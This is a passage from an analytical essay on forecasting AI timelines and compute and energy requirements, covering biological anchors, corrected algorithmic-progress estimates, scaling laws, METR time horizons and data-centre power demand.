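He illustrates the problem with a joke law: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew this law was true, we would know only that the danger was growing. We couldn't predict when the disaster would happen, because we don't know the current minimum.

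We can't obviously infer R from a figure for the brain. Evolution made the brain by blind search, while engineers can understand a problem and skip most of the attempts a blind search would make, so the computation evolution needed may be a poor guide to what engineers need. Defenders of anchors can reply that the two searches aren't independent, since artificial neural networks began as a rough imitation of neurons and some developers still study the brain for ideas. This makes the brain more relevant to neural networks than to an arbitrary program, but it doesn't give us a way to convert a figure for the brain into one for a neural network.

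Yudkowsky also criticizes the record of such forecasts. Charles Platt observed that people tend to predict strong AI about 30 years ahead no matter when they are asked, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 32 years away. *Bio Anchors* reproduces Alexander's summary of the exchange, in which an invented spokesman for Open Philanthropy answers that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if used in earlier years. Yudkowsky's character replies that people keep trying this and it has never worked.

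The pattern is some reason for suspicion but weak evidence against any particular calculation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, but warns that the finding comes from a limited set of predictions. Krauss also used a brain figure but got 120 years. The spokesman's defence is weaker now, though, because people who put 2025 data into a model derived from Cotra's no longer get a date near 2050.

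### The brain as a soft upper limit

Karnofsky defends the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He values the anchors for setting limits on AI timelines rather than for predicting an exact date.

The argument for an upper limit starts with the amount of computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. Evolution had no foresight. Engineers do, and they can copy good ideas from biology, so they probably need no more computation than evolution used. If that much computing power becomes affordable by some date, AI will probably arrive by then, and perhaps much earlier. Engineers could take a different path from evolution, as long as it required no more computation.

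Cotra calculated about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century even using the evolution anchor alone. In 2020, this was a useful reply to people who thought human-level AI was centuries away.

But this limit is uncertain, because the 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating predators, weather and food in enough detail to make intelligence an advantage, which could take far more computation than simulating the brains. A limit based on the lifetime or horizon anchors avoids that problem, but it assumes that networks can learn from the available training data about as well as Cotra supposed. All of these limits also depend on how many FLOP/s match a brain, which is uncertain.

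Yudkowsky's character could accept most of this. He is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. He objects to inferring an approximate date from an upper limit, and Cotra's headline year of 2052 makes it easy for readers to do that even if Karnofsky doesn't.

### What Cotra and Davidson got wrong

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate model in 2023. In this model, AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of the work, so progress accelerates as machines replace researchers. Only a few years could then separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can fully replace researchers. Alexander says this change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

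In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with what had happened since 2020, using data from Epoch AI. Most of his corrections also apply to Cotra's forecast. The central quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. According to Alexander's review of the comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

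| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. The expected growth in effective compute and the measured growth in physical compute are both 3.6 by coincidence.

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. They didn't allow for longer training runs, which explains part of the error in physical compute. But most of the error was in algorithmic progress, the part of the model Cotra said she had spent the least time on.

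Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed longer halving times for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise the training of something nobody has built yet. Using 16 months would have raised her growth rate only from 3.6 to about 4.7, so her choice of evidence accounts for more of the error than her cautious adjustment does. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods at the frontier were improving faster.

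With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030. A simpler calculation shows where the change comes from by dividing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude that developers faced in 2020 by different rates of progress.

| Assumed growth | Factor per year | Time to close the gap | Effect of an anchor wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss's rate for computer efficiency | 1.26 | 120 years | 30 years |
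| Cotra and Davidson's rates | 3.6 | 21.6 years | 5.4 years |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 17.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 years | 2.9 years |

Counting from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the rates Cotra and Davidson expected and in about 2032 at the measured rates. Davidson's corrected model gives an earlier year because it includes AI's help with research. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she didn't expect spending to keep growing at the same rate for decades. The measured rates may not last either, so the bottom row isn't a safe forecast.

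The last column of the table matters most for brain-based forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can move the date by decades. That is true at Krauss's rate, where a 1,000-fold error moves the date by 30 years, but at the rates of the early 2020s the same error moves it by three years. Even an error that large about the brain therefore mattered less than assuming that algorithms improve by 30% a year when they were improving by 200%. If growth slows sharply before developers reach the required amount, errors about the brain will again move the date by decades.

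### Whether the corrected forecast vindicates the anchors

Alexander gives Cotra considerable credit for expecting progress to come mainly from more computation, as it did. He thinks her forecast would have looked far-sighted six years later if two of its numbers had been right, and that correcting the number for algorithmic progress alone would have brought it very close.

Alexander also thinks the results count against part of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, and as of 2026 Alexander doesn't think that has happened. Models that use more computation while answering arrived around 2024, and he considers them a real change, but a smaller one than Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He concluded that AI would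 come sooner than Cotra's median, which Alexander considers basically right.

Yudkowsky deserves more credit than that, because his character said the growth of knowledge was much harder to quantify than computing power. Algorithmic progress is the fall in R as K rises. At 3.0 times a year, it cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 240 in five years. Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because she misjudged how quickly growing knowledge was reducing the requirement. Her model included a term for this, so the value could be corrected later, but the model offered no way to determine the right value in advance.

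The corrected date is poor evidence that the anchors are accurate. At the measured growth rates, developers starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP would reach AI in 2029 if it needs 10^32 FLOP by 2020 methods, and in 2035 if it needs 10^38. Both dates look reasonable to many people today, even though the requirements differ by a factor of a million. Someone who guessed 10^35 at random in 2020 and knew the true growth rates would have done as well as someone who had studied neurons.

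Alexander also argues in the anchors' favour that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He leaves open whether the method worked as intended or by luck.

So far, the corrected forecast has only been compared with current opinion. A stricter test would compare its date with the date human-level or transformative AI arrived, but people don't agree that it has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the step from brain-equivalent compute to general intelligence is an assumption, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model. Current opinion isn't independent evidence, since many of the people who hold it have read these models.

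Grok 4 provides a rough test of the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Its training in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient each year, 2020 methods would have needed about 240 times as much compute, or roughly 10^29 FLOP. This is ten times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not cause anything like an industrial revolution. The median therefore looks too low, although Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast and allowed a wide range around its median. If growth continues at the measured rate, developers will reach the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP in about 2027, which will test a larger share of her forecast.

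Alexander thinks measurements of AI agents have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. When he wrote, they could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's is how long a model waits for feedback during training. If a model trained mainly to predict the next token can do tasks that take people hours, training with quick feedback may be enough to teach long tasks, which would favour the short-horizon anchor. Developers now also train models on long tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

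Cotra's stated uncertainty also failed to cover her error, since she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for chip prices and algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out that she based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the anchors across more than ten orders of magnitude but allowed little uncertainty in her single number for yearly progress, which affected the date much more.

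### Stiefel and Coggan's energy equation

Stiefel and Coggan applied the recipe to energy. They concluded that superintelligence, meaning AI significantly smarter than people, is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more power than any country can generate. Their equation is:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_ASI is the power that a superintelligence needs and E_brain is the brain's 12 watts. The efficiency factor f is how many times more power a computer needs for the same work. G is the number of people the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. Stiefel and Coggan set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. For a machine that surpasses one person, and for one that surpasses all eight billion together, they get:

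12 watts × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 watts

12 watts × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 watts

American power stations could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts in 2022, so even the lower result is 800 times too much.

The efficiency factor comes from the Blue Brain Project's mouse-brain simulation, which would draw 2.7 gigawatts if scaled up to a human brain's 10^11 neurons. Stiefel and Coggan say that this makes the brain 9 × 10^8 times more efficient, but the division gives:

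2.7 × 10^9 watts ÷ 12 watts = 2.3 × 10^8

They then multiply by 30,000 to correct for the simulation's slowness. Correcting the division lowers f from 2.7 × 10^13 to about 6.8 × 10^12, and the two results fall to 2.4 × 10^14 and 1.9 × 10^24 watts. The power for simulating one brain falls from over 300 terawatts to 81. This fourfold error makes little difference to their conclusion. The factor f is the simulation's power divided by the brain's, so when they multiply it by the brain's power, the brain's 12 watts cancel out, leaving the power needed to run Blue Brain's software at human scale and in real time.

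Their own figures suggest a much larger reduction. They calculate that the human-scale simulation needs 14.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The supercomputer Frontier, which they also describe, performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. Hardware as efficient as Frontier would therefore need about 180 megawatts, not 2.7 gigawatts.

They also allow that leaving out precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. That would reduce their uncorrected figure for surpassing one person to 0.97 terawatts, which is already below American generating capacity. The corrected figure would fall to 0.24 terawatts, or about 16 gigawatts with Frontier's efficiency. These are still huge amounts of power for one mind, but they contradict the claim that under any reasonable assumptions superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial country can supply.

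Stiefel and Coggan need the factor of eight billion to support that conclusion. They say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, and that they want only a rough allowance for group intelligence, but their equation multiplies by the whole population. It also treats intelligence as proportional to power, so being three times as smart takes three times the power.

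The result depends mostly on the premise that equal intelligence needs equally complex computation. The simulation runs at 14.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for eight hours per simulated second, so it does about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of a brain's activity, some 400 million times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and an H100 supplies it on 700 watts, f is only 58. The same equation then gives about 2 kilowatts for surpassing one person, about what an electric kettle draws, and 17 terawatts for surpassing everyone, roughly all the power humanity uses.

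Stiefel and Coggan would reject Carlsmith's figure because they hold that clever algorithms are neither robust nor adaptable, and so can't be truly intelligent. They regard their estimate as a lower limit, since the simulation leaves out much of what happens inside cells. If thinking depends on all that detail, they are right to expect enormous energy use. But the equation can't show that thinking depends on it, because they already assume this when they choose f.

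### The brain figure inside an economic model

Some forecasts that seem unrelated to the brain also still use brain estimates. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy. Users can change the model's inputs and see the effects on growth, investment and wages. Two of the default inputs come from work on the brain.

Epoch AI took its default for the training compute needed to automate every task, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's report. The range is 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. In the model, automation starts to rise noticeably at about 10^30.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in effective compute after that automates another 15% of tasks, until machines can do them all at 10^36.5 FLOP. The timing of changes across the simulated economy therefore depends on Cotra's anchors.

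This default is probably too high if one accepts Cotra's anchors. The weighted average of her exponents is about 34.6, nearly two orders of magnitude lower. She also stated her requirements for 2020 methods, while *GATE* measures effective compute from the start of 2025. Five years of algorithmic progress at the measured rate should have reduced the requirement by more than another two orders of magnitude, and the explanation of the default doesn't mention adjusting for this. Together, the two differences equal about four years of progress at 10.7 times a year.

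The other brain-based default is the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raised it to 10^24 FLOP a year because the brain is "known to be highly efficient". In the model, a dollar of hardware supplies 10^18 FLOP a year, so the adjustment raises the cost of the hardware needed to replace one worker on the hardest tasks from about $32,000 to $1 million.

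If "efficient" refers to energy, it is a poor reason for this adjustment, because an organ can use little energy per operation and still perform more operations than a task requires. Yudkowsky would adjust in the opposite direction. Epoch AI calls the figure highly uncertain and allows two orders of magnitude on either side. A user who thinks the brain is wasteful can enter 10^22 instead, which puts the cost of hardware to replace the worker at $10,000.

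## Forecasting resource needs from measured trends

Forecasters can extrapolate from existing AI systems without having to decide what counts as one operation in a brain. They can estimate how much computation a model took to train, how well it scores on tests and what it costs to run, and then extend the trends in those numbers. But the records cover only a few years, and people who fit lines to similar data get very different slopes.

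### The compute needed for a fixed score

Algorithmic progress was the trend that contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast. Researchers measure it by choosing a test score, finding the model that reached it with the least training compute each year, and tracking how quickly that amount falls. The compute needed to match AlexNet's score fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated contribution of better methods depends on the score chosen. An old design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard score, which makes better methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

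*Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024, used a formula instead of a single score. It starts from a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's size, its training data and its error:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The study treated each year's improvement in methods as equivalent to an increase in N and D. It found that the training compute language models needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. This matches the rate in the review of Cotra's forecast.

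Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises when developers use more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires families of models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each.

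| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

The average k is 0.168, which gives a yearly rise in b of 0.297. The yearly fall is then a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement in newer models, so the formula attributes more of it to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, their range is 1 to 50.

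The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took models released between 2023 and 2025 and, for each of several capability levels, drew a trend line through the successive models that reached it with record-low compute. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and an average using his own weights for the levels was nearly 60-fold.

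The slopes Scher combined range from twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another, so neither their median nor their average is precise. One critic suspected that the result came from two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, because any careful successor would look efficient beside them. The critic withdrew this objection after Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

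### Catching up and breaking new ground

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which he calls catch-up progress. Cotra needed to know how much new methods help developers reach abilities that no model has yet. That is harder to measure because nobody trained an enormous model with the methods of 2012 for comparison.

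Catching up is in some ways easier than being first. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, and they may know roughly how the first developer reached it. They can also train a small model on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

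Newer models can also need less computation to train but more to run. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens in its answers. Someone who uses the model heavily could therefore spend more on computation overall, despite the saving in training.

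Some of the progress credited to better algorithms probably comes from better data. Epoch AI's article notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Developers now filter their training text heavily, and they generate much of it for the tasks they want a model to do. The article's guess is that improvements in algorithms and data together cut the compute needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, but it says this guess could change from day to day.

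Forecasts depend heavily on whether the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold or 20-fold a year. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as many operations as a human upbringing, using Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls 20-fold a year, developers will be able to match it with a human upbringing's worth of computation in 2027, about two years after its release. If it falls threefold a year, they will have to wait until 2031.

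### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small modern language models, removing one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error.

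Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before transformers. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76, whereas the 2024 study's result implied about 22,000.

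Larger runs might account for most of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with more compute, the transformers' advantage grew. They extrapolated both trends to the size of training runs in 2023 and got a total saving of 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 a year since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together account for 88% of that saving, measured in orders of magnitude.

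Their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, and they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude of compute, so the 3,360 figure could be far off. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The experiments are stronger evidence that savings can depend on scale than they are for the size of those savings.

If savings do depend on scale, the usual arithmetic is wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. This treats the 3 as something developers would get even if they stopped buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple formulas, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

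C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. The first formula gives a capability of 1,000, and doubling A doubles it. The second gives 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A changes nothing, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithm. Doubling T instead raises capability to 400. The second formula is an extreme case, but it shows how algorithmic progress could stall if training runs stopped growing.

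The same paper offers another reading of Gundlach's result. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that work well at small scale, and we don't know how many such methods exist. A method that learned as efficiently as a child would be one of them. Epoch AI's article adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

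### Falling prices and rising bills

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. *The Price of Progress* (MIT FutureTech, 2025) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for competition between companies and cheaper hardware, the researchers estimated that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year.

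The price of a token has fallen faster than that. Scher calculated that it fell 37- to 82-fold a year for a given capability level, depending on how he averaged the levels. But token prices exaggerate the saving, since recent models often write far more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by measuring the cost of completing the whole test.

MIT FutureTech also found that the cost of running the newest models on these tests rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If testing today's best model costs $1,000, getting the same score next year could cost $100 to $200, but testing next year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Developers use larger models and let them reason for longer. In measurements by Chung and colleagues, a reasoned answer already takes about 25 times as much energy as an ordinary chat reply.

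"AI is getting cheaper" and "AI is getting more expensive" can both be true. The falling price is the right basis for forecasting the cost of an ability that models already have, but the first machine to do a scientist's job will probably cost close to the most that developers can afford.

### Small solutions usually come later

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in 2025, is an example of how small a solution can become. It has 7 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-J. She tested it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It solved about 45% of the first ARC-AGI set and 8% of the harder second one, better than many large language models of the time.

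The model needs fewer weights because it uses the same small network repeatedly to improve a draft answer, so it performs more operations than its size suggests. It also can do only the task it was trained on. A version trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze or understand a question in English. A large language model can attempt all three kinds of puzzle and explain its answer, and much of its size supports that range.

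This is a compressed process of the kind Sandberg described, but it came late. ARC-AGI had existed since 2019, and Jolicoeur-Martineau was simplifying an earlier model with 27 million weights. Chess programs similarly moved from Deep Blue's supercomputer to phones. People generally find a small solution more easily once they have a larger one, because they can remove a part and check whether the result still works.

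Models for some abilities may not shrink as much. Puzzles and sorting tasks have exact answers that show the designer what a model can leave out, but much other work doesn't. A forecast for general AI therefore shouldn't base the size of the first training run on the smallest puzzle solver, though that solver is a good reason to think later systems could be smaller than the first.

### Extending the scaling laws

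In its Direct Approach, Epoch AI tries to estimate the training compute needed for AI that can do human work, without using any figure for the brain. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, the model should be able to write scientific papers.

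The scaling law connects this test to compute. The avoidable part of a model's error, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives the judge on average. When it halves, the judge has to read about twice as much. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the avoidable error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.154. To make the judge read ten times as much, a developer therefore needs:

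10^(1 ÷ 0.154) = 10^6.5, or about 3 million times as much compute

The compute estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 with different training text and a different way of dividing it into tokens. With that exponent, the same improvement would take more than 50 billion times as much compute. Neither number is a forecast, but together they show how uncertain a long extrapolation is, even when the curve fits the existing data well.

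The method is meant to give an upper limit, because a machine can often do a job without passing for a person, as a cash register does. To turn the limit into something more like a best guess, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* moves every estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. This rough adjustment lowers a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30, a factor of 100.

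The tool then allows for algorithmic progress, starting from a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. Like Cotra's, this rate comes from image recognition, but users can adjust it for other kinds of AI. The approach covers only work that someone can do in writing, and it assumes that developers can find enough suitable text to train on.

A less ambitious method predicts test scores instead of human-level work. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest score developers could expect from a given amount of training compute. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six tests, the errors were below 2%. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the limit estimated from earlier ones.

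This is encouraging for forecasting from a compute budget over a year or two. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with claims that better methods cut the compute needed tenfold every year, since later models should then have exceeded the old limits on most tests. Part of the explanation may be that the curves flatten near the top of a test, where little room is left to improve.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

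METR measures AI ability by time horizon, which is easier to interpret than a test score. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months.

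METR can no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To measure longer horizons, METR needs many tasks that take people days, and it has to pay people to do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that other leading tests also often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores.

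A horizon doesn't directly measure resources, but a forecaster can combine it with the growth of training compute, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at about fivefold a year for the largest runs. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, leading models would reach a one-month horizon in just over a year, and the largest runs would then use about 6 times as much compute as now. If it doubles every seven months, that would take two years, and the largest runs would use 24 times as much.

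This calculation doesn't involve the brain. It assumes that methods will keep improving and spending will keep rising together, as they have so far, so it can't show what would happen if spending stopped. Completing a task half the time is also a low standard for many jobs, and METR's tasks are mostly much tidier than real work.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend another way, using their capability score to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. The score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The leading score has been rising by 0.55 a year, which corresponds to the horizon growing about 7.6-fold each year. They extended that line to October 2028 and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks.

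Even the conversion from score to working time is imprecise. They expected a score of about 4.4, which their formula converts to roughly 1,900 hours. That is 11 weeks of continuous work or 48 weeks at 40 hours each. The slope of the trend may also change. Someone extending it in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's models, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

AI could change the trends further by doing AI research itself. Tadepalli modelled whether this could make progress accelerate without any more chips or human researchers. That requires AI to take over more research tasks quickly enough, and the same chips to yield more AI research quickly enough. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within their uncertainty.

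The rate of algorithmic progress was the largest source of uncertainty, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Knowing it would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs would. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, so if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best methods help only in large runs, the probability of acceleration is below 49%.

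### From cost per task to total demand

AI's total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes. If the energy per task falls fivefold in a year and people ask for ten times as many tasks, total use doubles. The economist William Stanley Jevons described something similar in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal. Cheaper answers make AI worth using for jobs nobody would have paid for at the old price, such as checking every line of a program each time someone changes it.

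Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds signs that demand for AI computation is outgrowing supply. The number of tokens that AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across the industry, while the world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, the price of using large models is likely to rise, and ordinary users will move to smaller models that can do what large ones did a year or so earlier.

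The number of tokens that existing chips can produce depends heavily on the length of each request. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, as in long programming sessions, they could produce only 500 million a second. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore use up the world's capacity even if people made no more requests.

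Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled each year, and that data centres' power needs have risen too, even though reaching a given level of ability now takes less energy. If this growth continues to the end of the decade, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that American industry used in 2025.

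The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth. It puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 for 2030. These totals equal average power use of 55 and 108 gigawatts. The 2030 projection for the whole world is only slightly higher than what AI alone could need in the United States if the recent trend continues. Data centres don't always run at full power, which accounts for some of the difference, but the two forecasts also differ on whether AI can keep growing as it has.

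How fast AI's resource use grows depends more on chips, sites and customers than on how efficiently a machine can think. Chip factories take years to build, so orders already placed limit how many chips companies can install in the next year or two. The chips also need buildings with a power supply. Ostrovsky says grid connections have been a bottleneck, and some companies have used their own gas turbines instead. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days this way. Electricity costs little compared with the chips, so companies that can afford the chips will usually find a way to power them.

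Customer demand is the hardest part to forecast. An announced data centre may never open if the expected revenue doesn't arrive, and one that opens may run far below capacity. A projection for next year can rely largely on chips already being made and sites already under construction, but one for 2030 depends mostly on what AI will be able to do and how much people will pay for it.
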